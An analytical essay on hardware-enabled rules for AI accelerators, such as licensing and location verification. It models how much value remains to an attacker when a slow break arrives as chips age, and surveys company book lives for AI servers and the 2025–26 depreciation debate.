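# How much value is left when a slow hardware attack on an AI chip is finally ready

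## Rules built into AI chips, and why a chip's age matters to an attacker

An accelerator is a chip for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Developers train and run large AI models on thousands of them. A handful of firms design and make nearly all accelerators, so the chips are an attractive point of control for governments. The United States already restricts their export to China, and some researchers want to go further by building rules into the hardware. A governed accelerator is one with a built-in mechanism that enforces or verifies a rule about its use.

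The owner of a chip with built-in rules has physical possession of it and can keep trying to defeat the mechanism that enforces them for as long as they like. But the chip loses value as newer ones come out, so an attack that takes four years to develop may unlock a chip that is hardly worth having. How far a designer can rely on this depends mostly on how long attacks take and how long chips stay useful, and there is evidence on both.

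### Two mechanisms

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs that came out of a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers. Two of them are enough for this section.

Offline licensing works like a prepaid electricity meter. A licence is a cryptographic key that lets one chip do a set amount of computation. A meter on the chip counts the work, possibly in clock cycles, and when the allowance runs out the chip shuts down or slows down until the operator obtains a new licence. The provider signs each licence, and the chip checks the signature against a key stored in memory that nobody should be able to alter. Each licence includes a serial number and the chip's identity, so an operator cannot reuse it or move it to another machine.

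If the provider stops issuing licences, perhaps because someone smuggled the chips or the owner broke an agreement, the chips stop working or lose much of their performance. Tampering that gets around the licence restores a chip's full speed, so the attacker gains all the computation the chip can still do.

Location verification estimates where a chip is by timing its replies. Servers at known places send the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a key unique to it. The delay shows the farthest the chip can be from each server, and using several servers narrows its location to a region. Late replies only make the estimate vaguer, and a regulator can choose to treat a vague estimate as a failed check. The method is coarse because internet traffic takes indirect routes. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group, puts the accuracy at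 about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell most pairs of countries apart, but not two towns on either side of a border.

A location check on its own only reveals that a chip has moved. An attacker who defeats it can run a smuggled chip that still appears to be at its approved address, and so avoids losing the chip or the supplier. If the regulator has paired the check with an automatic shutdown, the attacker gains the chip's remaining computation.

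Much of the underlying technology is already on sale. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne and colleagues for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the features that keep unauthorised apps off iPhones and let Google check the chips in its own data centres. But manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The report estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to add adequate hardware security. Until then, anyone relying on these mechanisms against a serious opponent should expect them to fail at some point and try to estimate when.

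### Breaks and lifetimes

A *break* is a working method of defeating the mechanism while keeping the chip usable. Usability matters because designers can make a chip erase the key it needs to start up when it detects tampering, which leaves the attacker with a chip that will not start. *Time to break* is the time from the start of serious work on an attack to the first working break. That work does not have to start on the day the chip goes on sale.

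Breaks differ greatly in how well they scale. A *design-wide break*, once found, works on every chip of a design at little extra cost per chip. Other breaks require a lot of *per-chip work*, meaning labour and equipment time that must be repeated for each chip. In an invented example, an attack costs $10 million to develop and the attacker holds 100,000 chips. If the break is design-wide, the cost is about $100 a chip, which is trivial compared with the price of an accelerator. If every chip also needs a week of a technician's time, the attacker needs about 2,000 working years of skilled labour, and the chips that are processed last keep ageing in the meantime.

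The "life" of a chip can mean three things. *Book life* is the number of years over which a company spreads the chip's cost in its accounts. This number is an estimate, and since 2025 investors and cloud companies have argued publicly about whether such estimates are too long. *Economic life* is the years during which running the chip brings in more than it costs. *Physical life* is the years until the chip fails. A chip can still earn money after its book value reaches zero, and it can be taken out of use while it still works because its output no longer pays for its electricity.

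The attacker gets the chip's *remaining value*, the part of its total value in use that still lies ahead on the day the attack works. This depends most directly on the chip's economic life, but it can differ between an owner who can buy a replacement and one who can't.

A *chip generation* is all the accelerators a company sells on one architecture, such as Nvidia's Hopper or its successor, Blackwell. *Carry-over* is the part of an attacker's work on one generation that still helps in attacking the next.

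### Who is attacking

How much this matters depends on the attacker. CNAS distinguishes three contexts, and O'Gara and colleagues use the same definitions. In a *minimally adversarial* context, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid being caught. An example would be a law-abiding cloud company that might be tempted to cut corners. In a *covertly adversarial* context, attackers will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught. In an *openly adversarial* context, they will spend very significant resources and do not care whether they are caught.

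A laboratory attack that takes years matters little in the minimally adversarial case, because nobody there would pay for it. Covert attackers might pay, but they also have to hide the tampering. CNAS suggests a cheaper defence against them, which is hardware that shows indelible traces of tampering. This could be secure enough where inspectors can visit from time to time. Inspection is useless against an open adversary, such as a government running smuggled chips in its own data centres. The defender can then rely only on the cost of the attack and the delay it imposes. The ageing of chips therefore matters most against open adversaries, but they also have the largest budgets for shortening the delay.

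### What existed by December 2026

Location verification was much further along than licensing. In 2025 O'Gara and colleagues described research on hardware licences for AI as nascent. As an example of a licensing scheme already in commercial use, they gave Intel On Demand, through which Intel's customers pay to unlock certain functions of its chips. Intel On Demand is a sales tool that was designed without hostile governments in mind.

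On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (younger cloud companies that mainly rent out accelerators) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It gave no date for the requirement to start, as Voltgrid News noted. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 so that customers could verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department's export-control office. The tool infers location from server telemetry and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). When Nvidia announced the requirement, the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre accelerators. For comparison, O'Gara and colleagues say a single frontier developer might use more than 100,000 H100s for training. It is debatable whether the tool makes an accelerator "governed" in the strict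 sense, since the customer has to deploy the software.

The main legislation is the US Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025. It would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips within a year of enactment. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which allows the mechanism to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and accepts periodic on-site audits. An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also lists certifications by US-headquartered companies and location checks through a trusted server. None of these named options is a licence that stops a chip from running. The Commerce Department could satisfy the Act through inspections and paperwork, without any change to the chips.

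The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed to join the package.

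People disagree about whether the tracking technology is ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have already demonstrated delay-based verification on H100s. Foster is probably right about feasibility, but a demonstration with a cooperative owner shows only that a chip nobody has tampered with can report its location, not how long an attacker would need to break the tracking.

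### The planned-obsolescence argument

In a short passage on "planned obsolescence", O'Gara and colleagues argue that the longer chips stay in service, the more time adversaries have to look for a way around their security. If accelerators last about three years, or a new generation arrives every two, an attack can do only limited damage before the chips it targets wear out or become obsolete. If each generation also fixes the vulnerabilities of the one before, it cuts ongoing attacks short and attackers have to start again.

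They also call for diversity in accelerator designs, so that breaking one design would expose only a fraction of all chips. The break would become less useful as the exposed chips became obsolete.

The passage joins the three-year life and the two-year cycle with an "or", but they limit an attack in different ways. A short life makes the old chips worthless by the time the break is ready. A new generation with repaired flaws protects only the new chips from that break, and the old ones keep running for as long as anyone finds them useful. If a chip lasts three years and the break takes four, an attacker who started on the day of purchase gets nothing. If the chip lasts six years, the same attacker gets two years of use, even if a new generation comes out every two years.

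The argument needs four premises, and the following sections test them one by one.

One assumption is that breaking a chip's security takes a long time. O'Gara and colleagues do not estimate how long, and their survey of the field includes evidence for and against this. Some of the laboratory equipment that attackers use is getting cheaper, but chips are also growing more complex, which makes particular security features harder to find.

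Another claim is that chips lose their value fast, but the three-year figure is explicitly an assumption. The passage cites a study of how long the GPUs in the Titan supercomputer survived, and Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, which records hardware failures during training. Both are evidence of how long chips physically last, whereas an attacker cares about how much value they have left. A chip that escapes early failure may stay worth running for much longer than three years, or for less.

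The argument also requires that little of an attacker's work carries over to new chip generations. But a designer can only fix flaws it knows about, and an attacker with a working break has strong reason to keep it secret.

The passage's last, unstated premise is that the attacker values chips as the market does. An ordinary cloud company retires an accelerator when it can buy a newer one that does the same work more cheaply. A buyer in China may not have that option. By Faisal's account, in December 2026 the US government was allowing Nvidia's H200 into China only case by case, and the defence package would bar sales of the newer Blackwell-class chips there for at least 18 months. Such a buyer's alternative to an old chip may be a worse chip or none, so the market price of a three-year-old accelerator in Virginia is a poor guide to what they would pay to unlock one.

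## Setting up the calculation of remaining value

An attacker who breaks a chip late can still use it in every year after the break. The remaining value is the total value of that use, and one formula covers most of the cases that matter.

### Building the formula

The calculation starts with r, the net value of running one chip for one year. This is the value of the chip's work to its owner minus the cost of running it. For an attacker, r should include only the value the attack adds, which is less if an unlicensed chip only slows down than if it stops working.

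No single value of r is correct, even for one model of chip. *AquiLLM* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the list price of an hour on an H100 was about $2 to $3.50 at specialist clouds and about $7 to $11 at the largest providers.

A chip's remaining value changes as the chip ages, so we write it as r(t), where t is the number of years since the sale. For an attacker who holds many chips, the total remaining value is r(t) times N(t), the number of chips that still work at time t.

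The attacker values gains less the later they arrive. Multiplying a gain that arrives after t years by e^(−ρt) accounts for this, where ρ (rho) is the attacker's yearly discount rate. For a company, ρ is roughly the cost of capital. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), which models the cost of running an AI server, uses 9.33% a year. A government racing a rival might discount later years much more steeply, because computing power that arrives after the race is of little use to it.

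That leaves two dates. T is the time at which the break works and L is the end of the chip's life, both in years from the sale. The value still ahead when the break works is then

V(T) = ∫ N(t) r(t) e^(−ρt) dt, from t = T to t = L.

The integral adds up the value of every moment between T and L. If T is later than L, V(T) is zero. The result is an amount of money discounted to the day of sale. Multiplying it by e^(ρT) gives the value as of the day of the break.

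Most of this setup follows from an established rule that, in equilibrium, an asset's price equals the discounted income its owner expects from it, net of operating costs. Katz (2015), in *A Primer on the Measurement of Net Stocks, Depreciation, Capital Services*, a manual on how US statistical agencies value equipment, calls this rule the fundamental equation of capital theory and traces it back more than a century. V(0) is that price for the whole batch of chips, and V(T) is the same sum without the first T years.

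Three of the symbols need some care.

T equals the time to break only if the attack begins on the day of the sale. An attacker with a head start has a smaller T.

L is normally the end of the chip's economic life, but that date can be unclear. GPUs in the French supercomputer Jean Zay run heavy workloads for five to six years and then lighter ones for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

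N(t) matters because chips in a batch do not all stop on the same day. Katz uses an example of six machines that last 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 years, for an average of four. At year four, two machines are still running, and three of the batch's 24 machine-years (12.5%) lie ahead. Assuming that every machine lasts the average four years would wrongly make a break at year four look worthless.

### Two shapes for the yearly value

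The simplest case is a chip that is worth the same amount every year until it stops. Keep N and r constant and set ρ to zero. The value left is N × r × (L − T), the total is N × r × L, and the share left is

1 − T/L.

The other case is a chip whose yearly value falls at a steady rate λ (lambda), so that r(t) = r₀e^(−λt), where r₀ is the rate at which the chip earns when new. Integrating from T to L gives N × r₀ × (e^(−λT) − e^(−λL)) / λ. Dividing by the same expression with T = 0 cancels everything in front, and the share left is

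(e^(−λT) − e^(−λL)) / (1 − e^(−λL)).

If value falls by about 26% a year (λ = 0.3) and the chip lasts six years, a break after two years leaves (0.549 − 0.165) / (1 − 0.165), or 46%, of the value.

| Life of the chip (L) | Yearly value | Break at 1 year | Break at 2 years | Break at 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | constant | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 3 years | falling, λ = 0.3 | 56% | 24% | 0% |
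| 5 years | constant | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 5 years | falling, λ = 0.3 | 67% | 42% | 10% |
| 6 years | constant | 83% | 67% | 33% |
| 6 years | falling, λ = 0.3 | 69% | 46% | 16% |

Doubling the chip's life from three years to six roughly doubles the value left after an attack that takes two years, whichever shape is right. If the attack takes four years, the value left rises from nothing to a sixth or a third, depending on the shape. So if the three-year life that O'Gara and colleagues assume is too short, their planned-obsolescence argument is much weaker, even if the rest of it is right.

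Whether a chip's value falls or stays constant matters more the later the break comes. On a six-year chip, a break is worth about a sixth less in the falling case than in the constant case if it comes after one year, and half as much if it comes after four. A designer whose chip can resist attack for about a year therefore mostly needs to know L, while one whose chip can resist for four years also needs a decent estimate of λ.

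A value of 0.3 for λ seems reasonable given how fast the price of computation falls. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) fits a 30% yearly fall to the purchase price of a unit of data-centre computation, which is a continuous rate of about 0.36. If an old chip has to compete with new ones on price, its yearly value should fall at roughly that rate. Using 0.36 instead of 0.3 lowers the six-year figures from 46% to 42% at two years and from 16% to 14% at four, so the table is not very sensitive to the exact value.

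Discounting at rate ρ works the same way as falling value, so when both are present, λ + ρ replaces λ in the formula. A 9.33% yearly discount on top of λ = 0.3 lowers the six-year figures to about 40% and 13%.

Real chips follow neither shape exactly. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected second-hand prices for two older Nvidia accelerators. By March 2026 the V100 had fallen from $10,000 at its 2018 release to $60, and the A100 from $12,000 in 2020 to $1,900. Both fell faster in percentage terms as they aged, as a chip with an end date would, because each year that passes is a larger part of the life that remains. If a chip lasted forever and its yearly value fell steadily, its price would drop by the same percentage every year. The prices therefore fit a finite L better than an endless decline, although the data don't start until three to four years after release.

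### Why book value misleads

A chip's book value can differ from the value still in the chip, so a company's accounts are not a reliable source for r(t). Companies publish their chips' book lives, and most use the straight-line method, which takes the same amount off each year. A chip with a six-year book life has a third of its cost left on the books after four years, whatever it is actually worth by then.

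The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes reporting rules for much of the world, distinguishes depreciation, as accountants use the term, from value in use. Its *International Accounting Standard 36 Impairment of Assets* (2004) defines depreciation as the "systematic allocation" of an asset's cost, less its residual value, over its useful life. It defines value in use as the present value of the cash flows the owner expects from the asset. Depreciation follows a schedule that the company picks in advance, while V(T) is meant to estimate value in use.

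The standard connects book value to value in use in only one direction. If the books show an asset at more than its owner could recover by using or selling it, the company must write it down. But book value can be far below value in use. For example, a chip with a four-year book life has a book value of zero at year four. If it provides the same value each year for six years, a third of its total value still remains at that point.

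A second mistake is to treat the decline in book value as the decline in r(t). Katz gives the example of a machine with a four-year life whose price falls in a straight line from 100 to 75, 50, 25 and then zero. He assumes a 9.2% return and 4% inflation in the price of new machines. The yearly services consistent with those prices are 1, 0.958, 0.917 and 0.875 of the first year's. The price falls mainly because the machine has fewer years left. At the start of its last year, it is worth a quarter of its price when new, but in that year it still delivers 87.5% of what it did in its first.

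If the real interest rate is zero, the match is exact, and constant services make the chip's price fall in a straight line. Straight-line book depreciation therefore corresponds to the constant rows of the table, which leave the attacker more value. Using the falling book value as r(t) in the formula counts the decline twice and gives a remaining share of (1 − T/L)². For a chip that lasts six years and an attack that takes four, that share is 11%, compared with 33% under constant services.

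None of this shows that chips actually earn a constant amount, because a company would use the same straight-line depreciation in its accounts for a chip whose rental price halved every two years.

A second-hand price is better evidence because it reflects what a buyer expects to get from the chip from the day of sale onward. It estimates V(T) for one chip, already discounted to that day. But that buyer could have bought a newer chip instead.

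### Shares and amounts

The table gives remaining value as shares because these can be calculated without prices. But an attacker pays for the attack in money, and a share alone doesn't show how much money is at stake.

A break that takes two years on three-year chips and one that takes four years on six-year chips both leave 33% of a chip's value in the constant case. But the first leaves one year of use per chip and the second leaves two, so the second is worth twice as much. In the falling case, the first leaves 24% and the second 16%, but the amounts are nearly equal because the six-year chip has a larger total value. They are 0.47 and 0.45 of what a new chip would earn in a year if its value held steady.

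Expressing the remaining value as a share also leaves out the number of chips. An attacker with 100 chips and one with 100,000 face the same percentage, but the second has a thousand times as much to gain from a break that works on every chip of that design. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes spreading licence checks throughout a chip, takes scale into account in its goal of preventing unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, even by a state that physically possesses them and does not hide what it is doing.

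The attack is profitable if the value left per chip, minus the cost of the work on each chip, multiplied by the number of chips, exceeds the cost of developing the break. It can easily be profitable for a large fleet when only 16% of the value is left, but can lose money for a small fleet even when 80% is left. A protection target stated as a percentage therefore also needs a fleet size and a price.

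### When the date of the break is uncertain

So far we have treated T as known, but nobody can predict when the attack will succeed, or whether it will succeed at all.

Multiplying the remaining share by the probability that the attack works accounts for outright failure. If an attack on six-year chips has a 50% chance of working, and would take two years, the expected share in the falling case is half of 46%, or 23%. The attacker pays for the attempt even if it fails.

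When the date of the break is uncertain, the expected remaining value is the average over the possible dates, which can differ from the value at the average date. Suppose chips last five years and the break is equally likely to arrive after two years or after six. In the constant case, the attacker gets 60% if it arrives after two years and nothing if it arrives after six, an average of 30%. The table gives 20% at the average date of four years. In the falling case, the average is 21%, against 10% at four years.

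The gap is starker with three-year chips. The same two possible dates leave an expected 17% of the value in the constant case and 12% in the falling case, but a break at the average date of four years is worth nothing. A designer who considered only the average date might therefore call the chips safe.

This happens because value cannot drop below zero. A break that comes one year after the chips are useless is no worse for the attacker than one that comes ten years after, while every year gained at the early end is worth having. (The attacker can also stop spending once the chips are too old to bother with.)

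Falling value adds to the effect even when both dates are within the chip's life. If an attack on six-year chips is equally likely to be ready after two years or six, the average remaining value is 23% in the falling case, compared with 16% if it is ready after exactly four years. In the constant case, both figures are 33%. V(T) curves upward whenever the yearly value N(t) r(t) e^(−ρt) is shrinking, and this creates the difference. If rents rose for a while, V(T) would curve downward during that time, and using the average date could then overstate the payoff.

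Both kinds of uncertainty fit into one formula. Let P(t) be the probability that the break is working by time t. Each chip-year counts only if the break exists by then, so the expected payoff is

∫ P(t) N(t) r(t) e^(−ρt) dt, from t = 0 to t = L.

If the attack may never succeed, P(t) levels off below 1. In an extreme case, a team has the same chance of success at every moment and an average wait of four years. For three-year chips with constant value, the formula gives an expected remaining share of 30%, while using the average date gives zero. Real hardware attacks probably don't behave like this, because they require groundwork before they can succeed. The true figure should therefore be lower, but still above zero unless success within three years is impossible.

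Economists know the same effect from "time lotteries", which pay a fixed reward at a random date. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) note in *Monotone Additive Statistics* that standard discounted utility theory predicts people will prefer a random date to a fixed date equal to its average. In experiments, many subjects prefer the fixed date. Attackers may do the same, and an agency that has to defend its budget every year could well avoid a project that might take two years or six. That would deter some attacks that look attractive on expected value. But it would be weak protection, because once an attack is under way, the designer's expected loss depends on P(t), not on the attacker's attitude to uncertain timing.

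The early part of P(t) matters most to someone setting a target, because a mechanism that lasts four years on average might almost never fail before year three, or it might fail in the first year a third of the time.

### Launch dates and running costs

T and L should both be counted from the sale of the chip, but a common mistake is to count T from the launch of its design. Suppose a design launches in January 2026, a chip with a five-year life is sold in January 2028, and a break works in January 2030. The chip is two years old when the break works, so in the constant case 60% of its use remains. Counting T from launch would give four years and a remaining value of 20%.

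This mistake is easy to make with published price curves, which normally count age from release. Cao and colleagues do this too, so a six-year point on their A100 curve includes cards that may have been in service for much less time. A falling market still affects a chip sold late, so r(0) for a chip sold in 2028 has to start from the rents that prevail that year.

Calculations of remaining value also often omit running costs. In a mid-2026 estimate, *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) puts the cost of an H100 at $1.89 an hour, of which $1.71 is the purchase price spread over three years and $0.18 is electricity. An attacker who already owns the chip has already spent the $1.71, so r excludes it but includes electricity, space, cooling and staff. The hosting and operating charges in *Who Pays for Thinking?* work out to about another $0.46 per chip-hour.

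These costs stay roughly level while the value of the chip's output falls, so subtracting them considerably reduces the share of value left after a break. Suppose a chip starts out earning at a rate of 100 a year, falling at λ = 0.3, and costs 20 a year to run. It stops covering its costs after about 5.4 years, so the running cost sets L. A break after two years leaves 31% of the net value, and a break after four years leaves 4%. With the same L but no running cost, the figures would be 44% and 13%.

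Ignoring these costs overstates the value left to the attacker, by an amount that depends on who the attacker is. Cao and colleagues, who ran a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s for a year, found that such old hardware is worth running only where electricity is cheap. If the invented chip costs 10 a year to run instead of 20, and does not fail first, it stays worth running for 7.7 years. A break after four years then leaves 14% of a larger total, which is nearly five times as much money as at the higher running cost.

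## How long companies say their AI chips last

The formula for remaining value uses L, the end of a chip's economic life. The easiest stand-in for L to find is the book life in company accounts. In late 2026 the largest AI companies gave most of their servers book lives of five to six years, about twice the three years that O'Gara and colleagues assume. But since November 2025 a prominent investor has accused the companies of choosing long book lives to make their profits look higher.

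### What a change of book life does

Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers and gives them a four-year book life. It pays the cash at once, but its accounts show an expense of $250 million a year for four years. After two years, with $500 million still on the books, the company decides that the servers will last six years in total. It spreads the $500 million over the next four years, so the yearly expense drops to $125 million. Compared with the old schedule, profit before tax is $125 million higher in each of years three and four. It is $125 million lower in each of years five and six, when the old schedule would have charged nothing, so the total expense is still $1 billion.

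US rules treat a new book life as a revised estimate that applies only from then on, according to *The Useful Life Question*, a guide to these disclosures by Alexander Parker, the head of an investment firm. The company therefore does not correct its first two years. It must disclose how much the revision changed that year's profit, and most of the dollar figures below come from such disclosures.

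The gain from a longer depreciation schedule shrinks as older servers pass the date when they would have been fully depreciated under the old one. When Amazon lengthened the estimated useful life of its servers in 2024, the saving was $897 million in the first quarter and $760 million in the third, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*.

### Book lives from 2020 to 2026

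*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) recounts that the "hyperscalers", the handful of companies with the largest data centres, once commonly said their servers lasted three or four years. Between 2020 and 2024 they lengthened these estimates, most of them more than once. By 2023 Microsoft, Alphabet and the neocloud CoreWeave had all reached six years.

The table combines Parker's and Hudson Labs' histories with the latest annual reports. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) compared those reports in October 2026. Parker had only press summaries of Oracle's filings.

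| Company | Changes to the book life of servers | Latest book life | Disclosed effect of the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 4 to 5 years in January 2022; 5 to 6 in January 2024; 6 to 5 for a subset in January 2025 | 5 to 6 years | 2025 net income $1.0 billion lower |
| Alphabet | 4 to 6 years in 2023 | Generally 6 years | 2023 net income $3.0 billion higher |
| Microsoft | 4 to 6 years in July 2022 | 2 to 6 years | Operating income about $3.7 billion higher in the first year (forecast) |
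| Meta | 4 to 5 years, then 5.5 for most servers in January 2025 | 5 to 5.5 years | 2025 net income $2.59 billion higher |
| Oracle | Lengthened, dates not given | 6 years | Not given |
| CoreWeave | 5 to 6 years in January 2023 | 6 years | 2023 expenses $20 million lower |

Amazon is the only company in the table that has shortened an estimated useful life. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, from the annual report filed in February 2026, attribute the change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI and machine learning. The change added $1.4 billion to Amazon's 2025 depreciation, though the company had expected it to reduce operating income by only about $0.7 billion. The effect was probably larger than expected partly because Amazon kept buying the kinds of equipment affected, since the extra expense rose from $217 million in the first quarter to about $500 million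 in the fourth.

Amazon describes that equipment only as a "subset" of its servers and networking gear, but the dollar figures allow a rough estimate of its size. Cutting a new server's life from six years to five raises its yearly expense by a thirtieth of its cost, from a sixth to a fifth. For most servers already in use, the increase is larger. The extra $1.4 billion therefore corresponds to at most about $42 billion of equipment, averaged over the year. According to Amazon (2026), its servers and networking gear had cost $113 billion by the end of 2024 and $172 billion a year later. So the shorter life probably covered less than a third of the total, and the rest stayed at six years.

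In the same weeks, Meta announced that it would extend the assumed useful life of its servers by half a year, to 5.5 years, and expected this to cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* puts the final reduction at $2.92 billion, which added $1.00 to Meta's earnings per share. The change raised Meta's profit by more than twice as much as Amazon's shorter estimate lowered Amazon's.

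Parker considers this split the most revealing fact in the debate. Two companies with similar hardware looked at the same evidence and changed their estimates in opposite directions. He thinks this shows how flexible the estimate is. That seems right, but their estimates also moved closer together. Before January 2025, Amazon used six years and Meta used five. Afterwards, Amazon used five for the equipment it thought AI was ageing fastest and Meta used 5.5 for most of its servers, so both stayed well above three years.

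### Burry's accusation

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, made the dispute public in November 2025. In posts on X, he accused Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle of overstating how long their equipment lasts, and called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". According to *Depreciation of GPUs* (Usvyatsky, 2025), Nvidia was releasing new chips every 12 to 18 months, and Burry put the real economic life of its hardware at two to three years.

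He estimated that the companies would understate their depreciation by a total of $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. He said this would overstate profits by 26.9% at Oracle and 20.8% at Meta by 2028. Oracle's true profit would then be about 79% of what it reported.

The Economist had similarly estimated in September 2025 that a three-year life would cut the yearly pre-tax profits of the same five companies by $26 billion, or about 8% (cited in Roytburg, 2025, *The 'Big Short' investor betting $1 billion against the AI bubble*). Burry's total averages $59 billion a year. Much of the difference probably comes from the years he chose, because the companies would own far more equipment by 2028.

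### How to build a figure like $176 billion

This kind of estimate needs only a record of spending and two possible lifespans for the equipment. If equipment costs $600, a six-year life gives an expense of $100 a year, while a three-year life gives $200 a year for three years and then nothing. If three years is right, the six-year schedule understates the expense by $100 in each of the first three years and overstates it by $100 in each of the next three.

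For a company that buys equipment every year, the understatement in any one year is therefore

(purchases in the latest three years − purchases in the three years before that) / 6.

*How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the capital spending of the four largest buyers at roughly $230 billion in 2024 and $380 billion in 2025. Some of that went on land and buildings. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that two-thirds of Microsoft's capital spending in the quarter to June 2026 went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs. Applying that share to all four buyers gives about $153 billion of equipment in 2024 and $253 billion in 2025. This example assumes that they bought $100 billion a year from 2021 to 2023, and that purchases stay at the 2025 level from 2026 onwards.

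| Billions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depreciation with a six-year life | 160 | 186 | 211 | 557 |
| Depreciation with a three-year life | 220 | 253 | 253 | 727 |
| Understatement | 60 | 68 | 42 | 170 |

A two-year life would raise the total to about $203 billion, so Burry's $176 billion falls within the range implied by his assumed life of two to three years. The match is partly luck, because the example leaves out Oracle, applies one company's equipment share to all of them, and does not account for Amazon and Meta using book lives below six years. Parker declines to endorse Burry's figure without a model that matches each company's purchases to its own schedule.

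In the formula, the total also depends heavily on how fast spending grows. If a company buys the same amount every year, the two brackets cancel and the understatement is zero, however wrong the book life is. In the example, the gap closes by 2030 because purchases stop growing after 2025.

Purchases actually kept growing. Zeoli reports that the four buyers planned to spend about $670 billion in 2026. Holding purchases at that level for three years, instead of at the 2025 level, raises the understatement from $170 billion to about $363 billion, even though the chips are the same. The $176 billion figure therefore doesn't show how fast chips lose value. The relevant claim is that they last two to three years, which is an assumption in the calculation.

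### The replies

Nvidia answered Burry in a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts. According to *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*, Nvidia defended depreciating chips over four to six years by saying that its A100s, released in 2020, were still heavily used and had "meaningful economic value". Burry said he stood by his analysis and was comparing Nvidia to Cisco, which sold equipment for the internet boom of the late 1990s, not to Enron.

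Nvidia has a stake in how long its chips are said to last, since customers can justify paying more for chips that last longer. Rajgopal (2026) also points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that an old chip still being busy doesn't prove that its owner's accounts are right. A chip may still be running in its sixth year but have earned most of its money in the first two. In that case, spreading its cost equally over the years makes the early profits look too high.

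But Burry and Nvidia were partly addressing different questions. Duprey (2026) observes in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* that Burry's argument is about accounting lives and reported earnings, and is compatible with older GPUs keeping some commercial value. An attacker cares about that commercial value. Even if Burry is right about Oracle's profits, a government that unlocked a batch of five-year-old A100s could still have chips worth running.

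Usvyatsky, who writes about company disclosures, rejects the word "fraud". Under US rules, a book life is management's best judgement of how long the company will benefit from the equipment. To call it an error, a critic would have to show that it was unreasonable given the information available at the time, or that the company had broken the rules. She also points out that Amazon and Alphabet lengthened the book lives of servers as a class, when many of their data centres contained mostly ordinary processors. She thinks the better complaint is that companies did not reconsider those lives once accelerators made up more of the fleet. She expected companies that used six years for GPUs to shorten that figure, as Amazon had.

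Another defence of the long lives is that large companies can move old chips to less demanding work. MBI Deep Dives criticised the long lives in early 2025 but now defends them. Its *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* argues that the newest chips take the most demanding training work, while the chips they displace move to running finished models and later to bulk jobs where speed matters less. This works best for a company with many kinds of work. A company that does only one kind might find its chips obsolete much sooner. Similarly, an attacking state that wants old accelerators only to train its most advanced model may get less out of them than one that would also use them to run models for millions of people.

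### The case against the accounting rules

In September 2026, the accounting site The Footnotes Analyst published the fullest defence of the estimates, an article by Cooper. He is not persuaded that they are unreasonable, and thinks critics are objecting to the wrong thing.

His first point is that two companies can correctly give the same machine different lives, because each is estimating how long it will use the machine itself. He adds that the difference matters less if the company with the shorter estimate expects to sell the machine afterwards. Depreciation covers only the cost minus the expected resale value. Suppose a server costs $100. A company that keeps it for six years, until it is worthless, charges $16.70 a year. A company that sells it for $50 after three years charges only the other $50, which is also $16.70 a year.

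Burry's critics could take this point further. The three-year row of the table above assumes that equipment is worth nothing after three years. If the companies could instead sell it for half its cost, depreciation over those years would be the same under the three-year and six-year schedules, and there would be no understatement on that equipment. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), a short version of Usvyatsky's analysis, mentions H100 systems trading at less than half the price of new ones by their third year. At those prices, depreciation over the three years would be higher under the three-year schedule, but less than twice as high.

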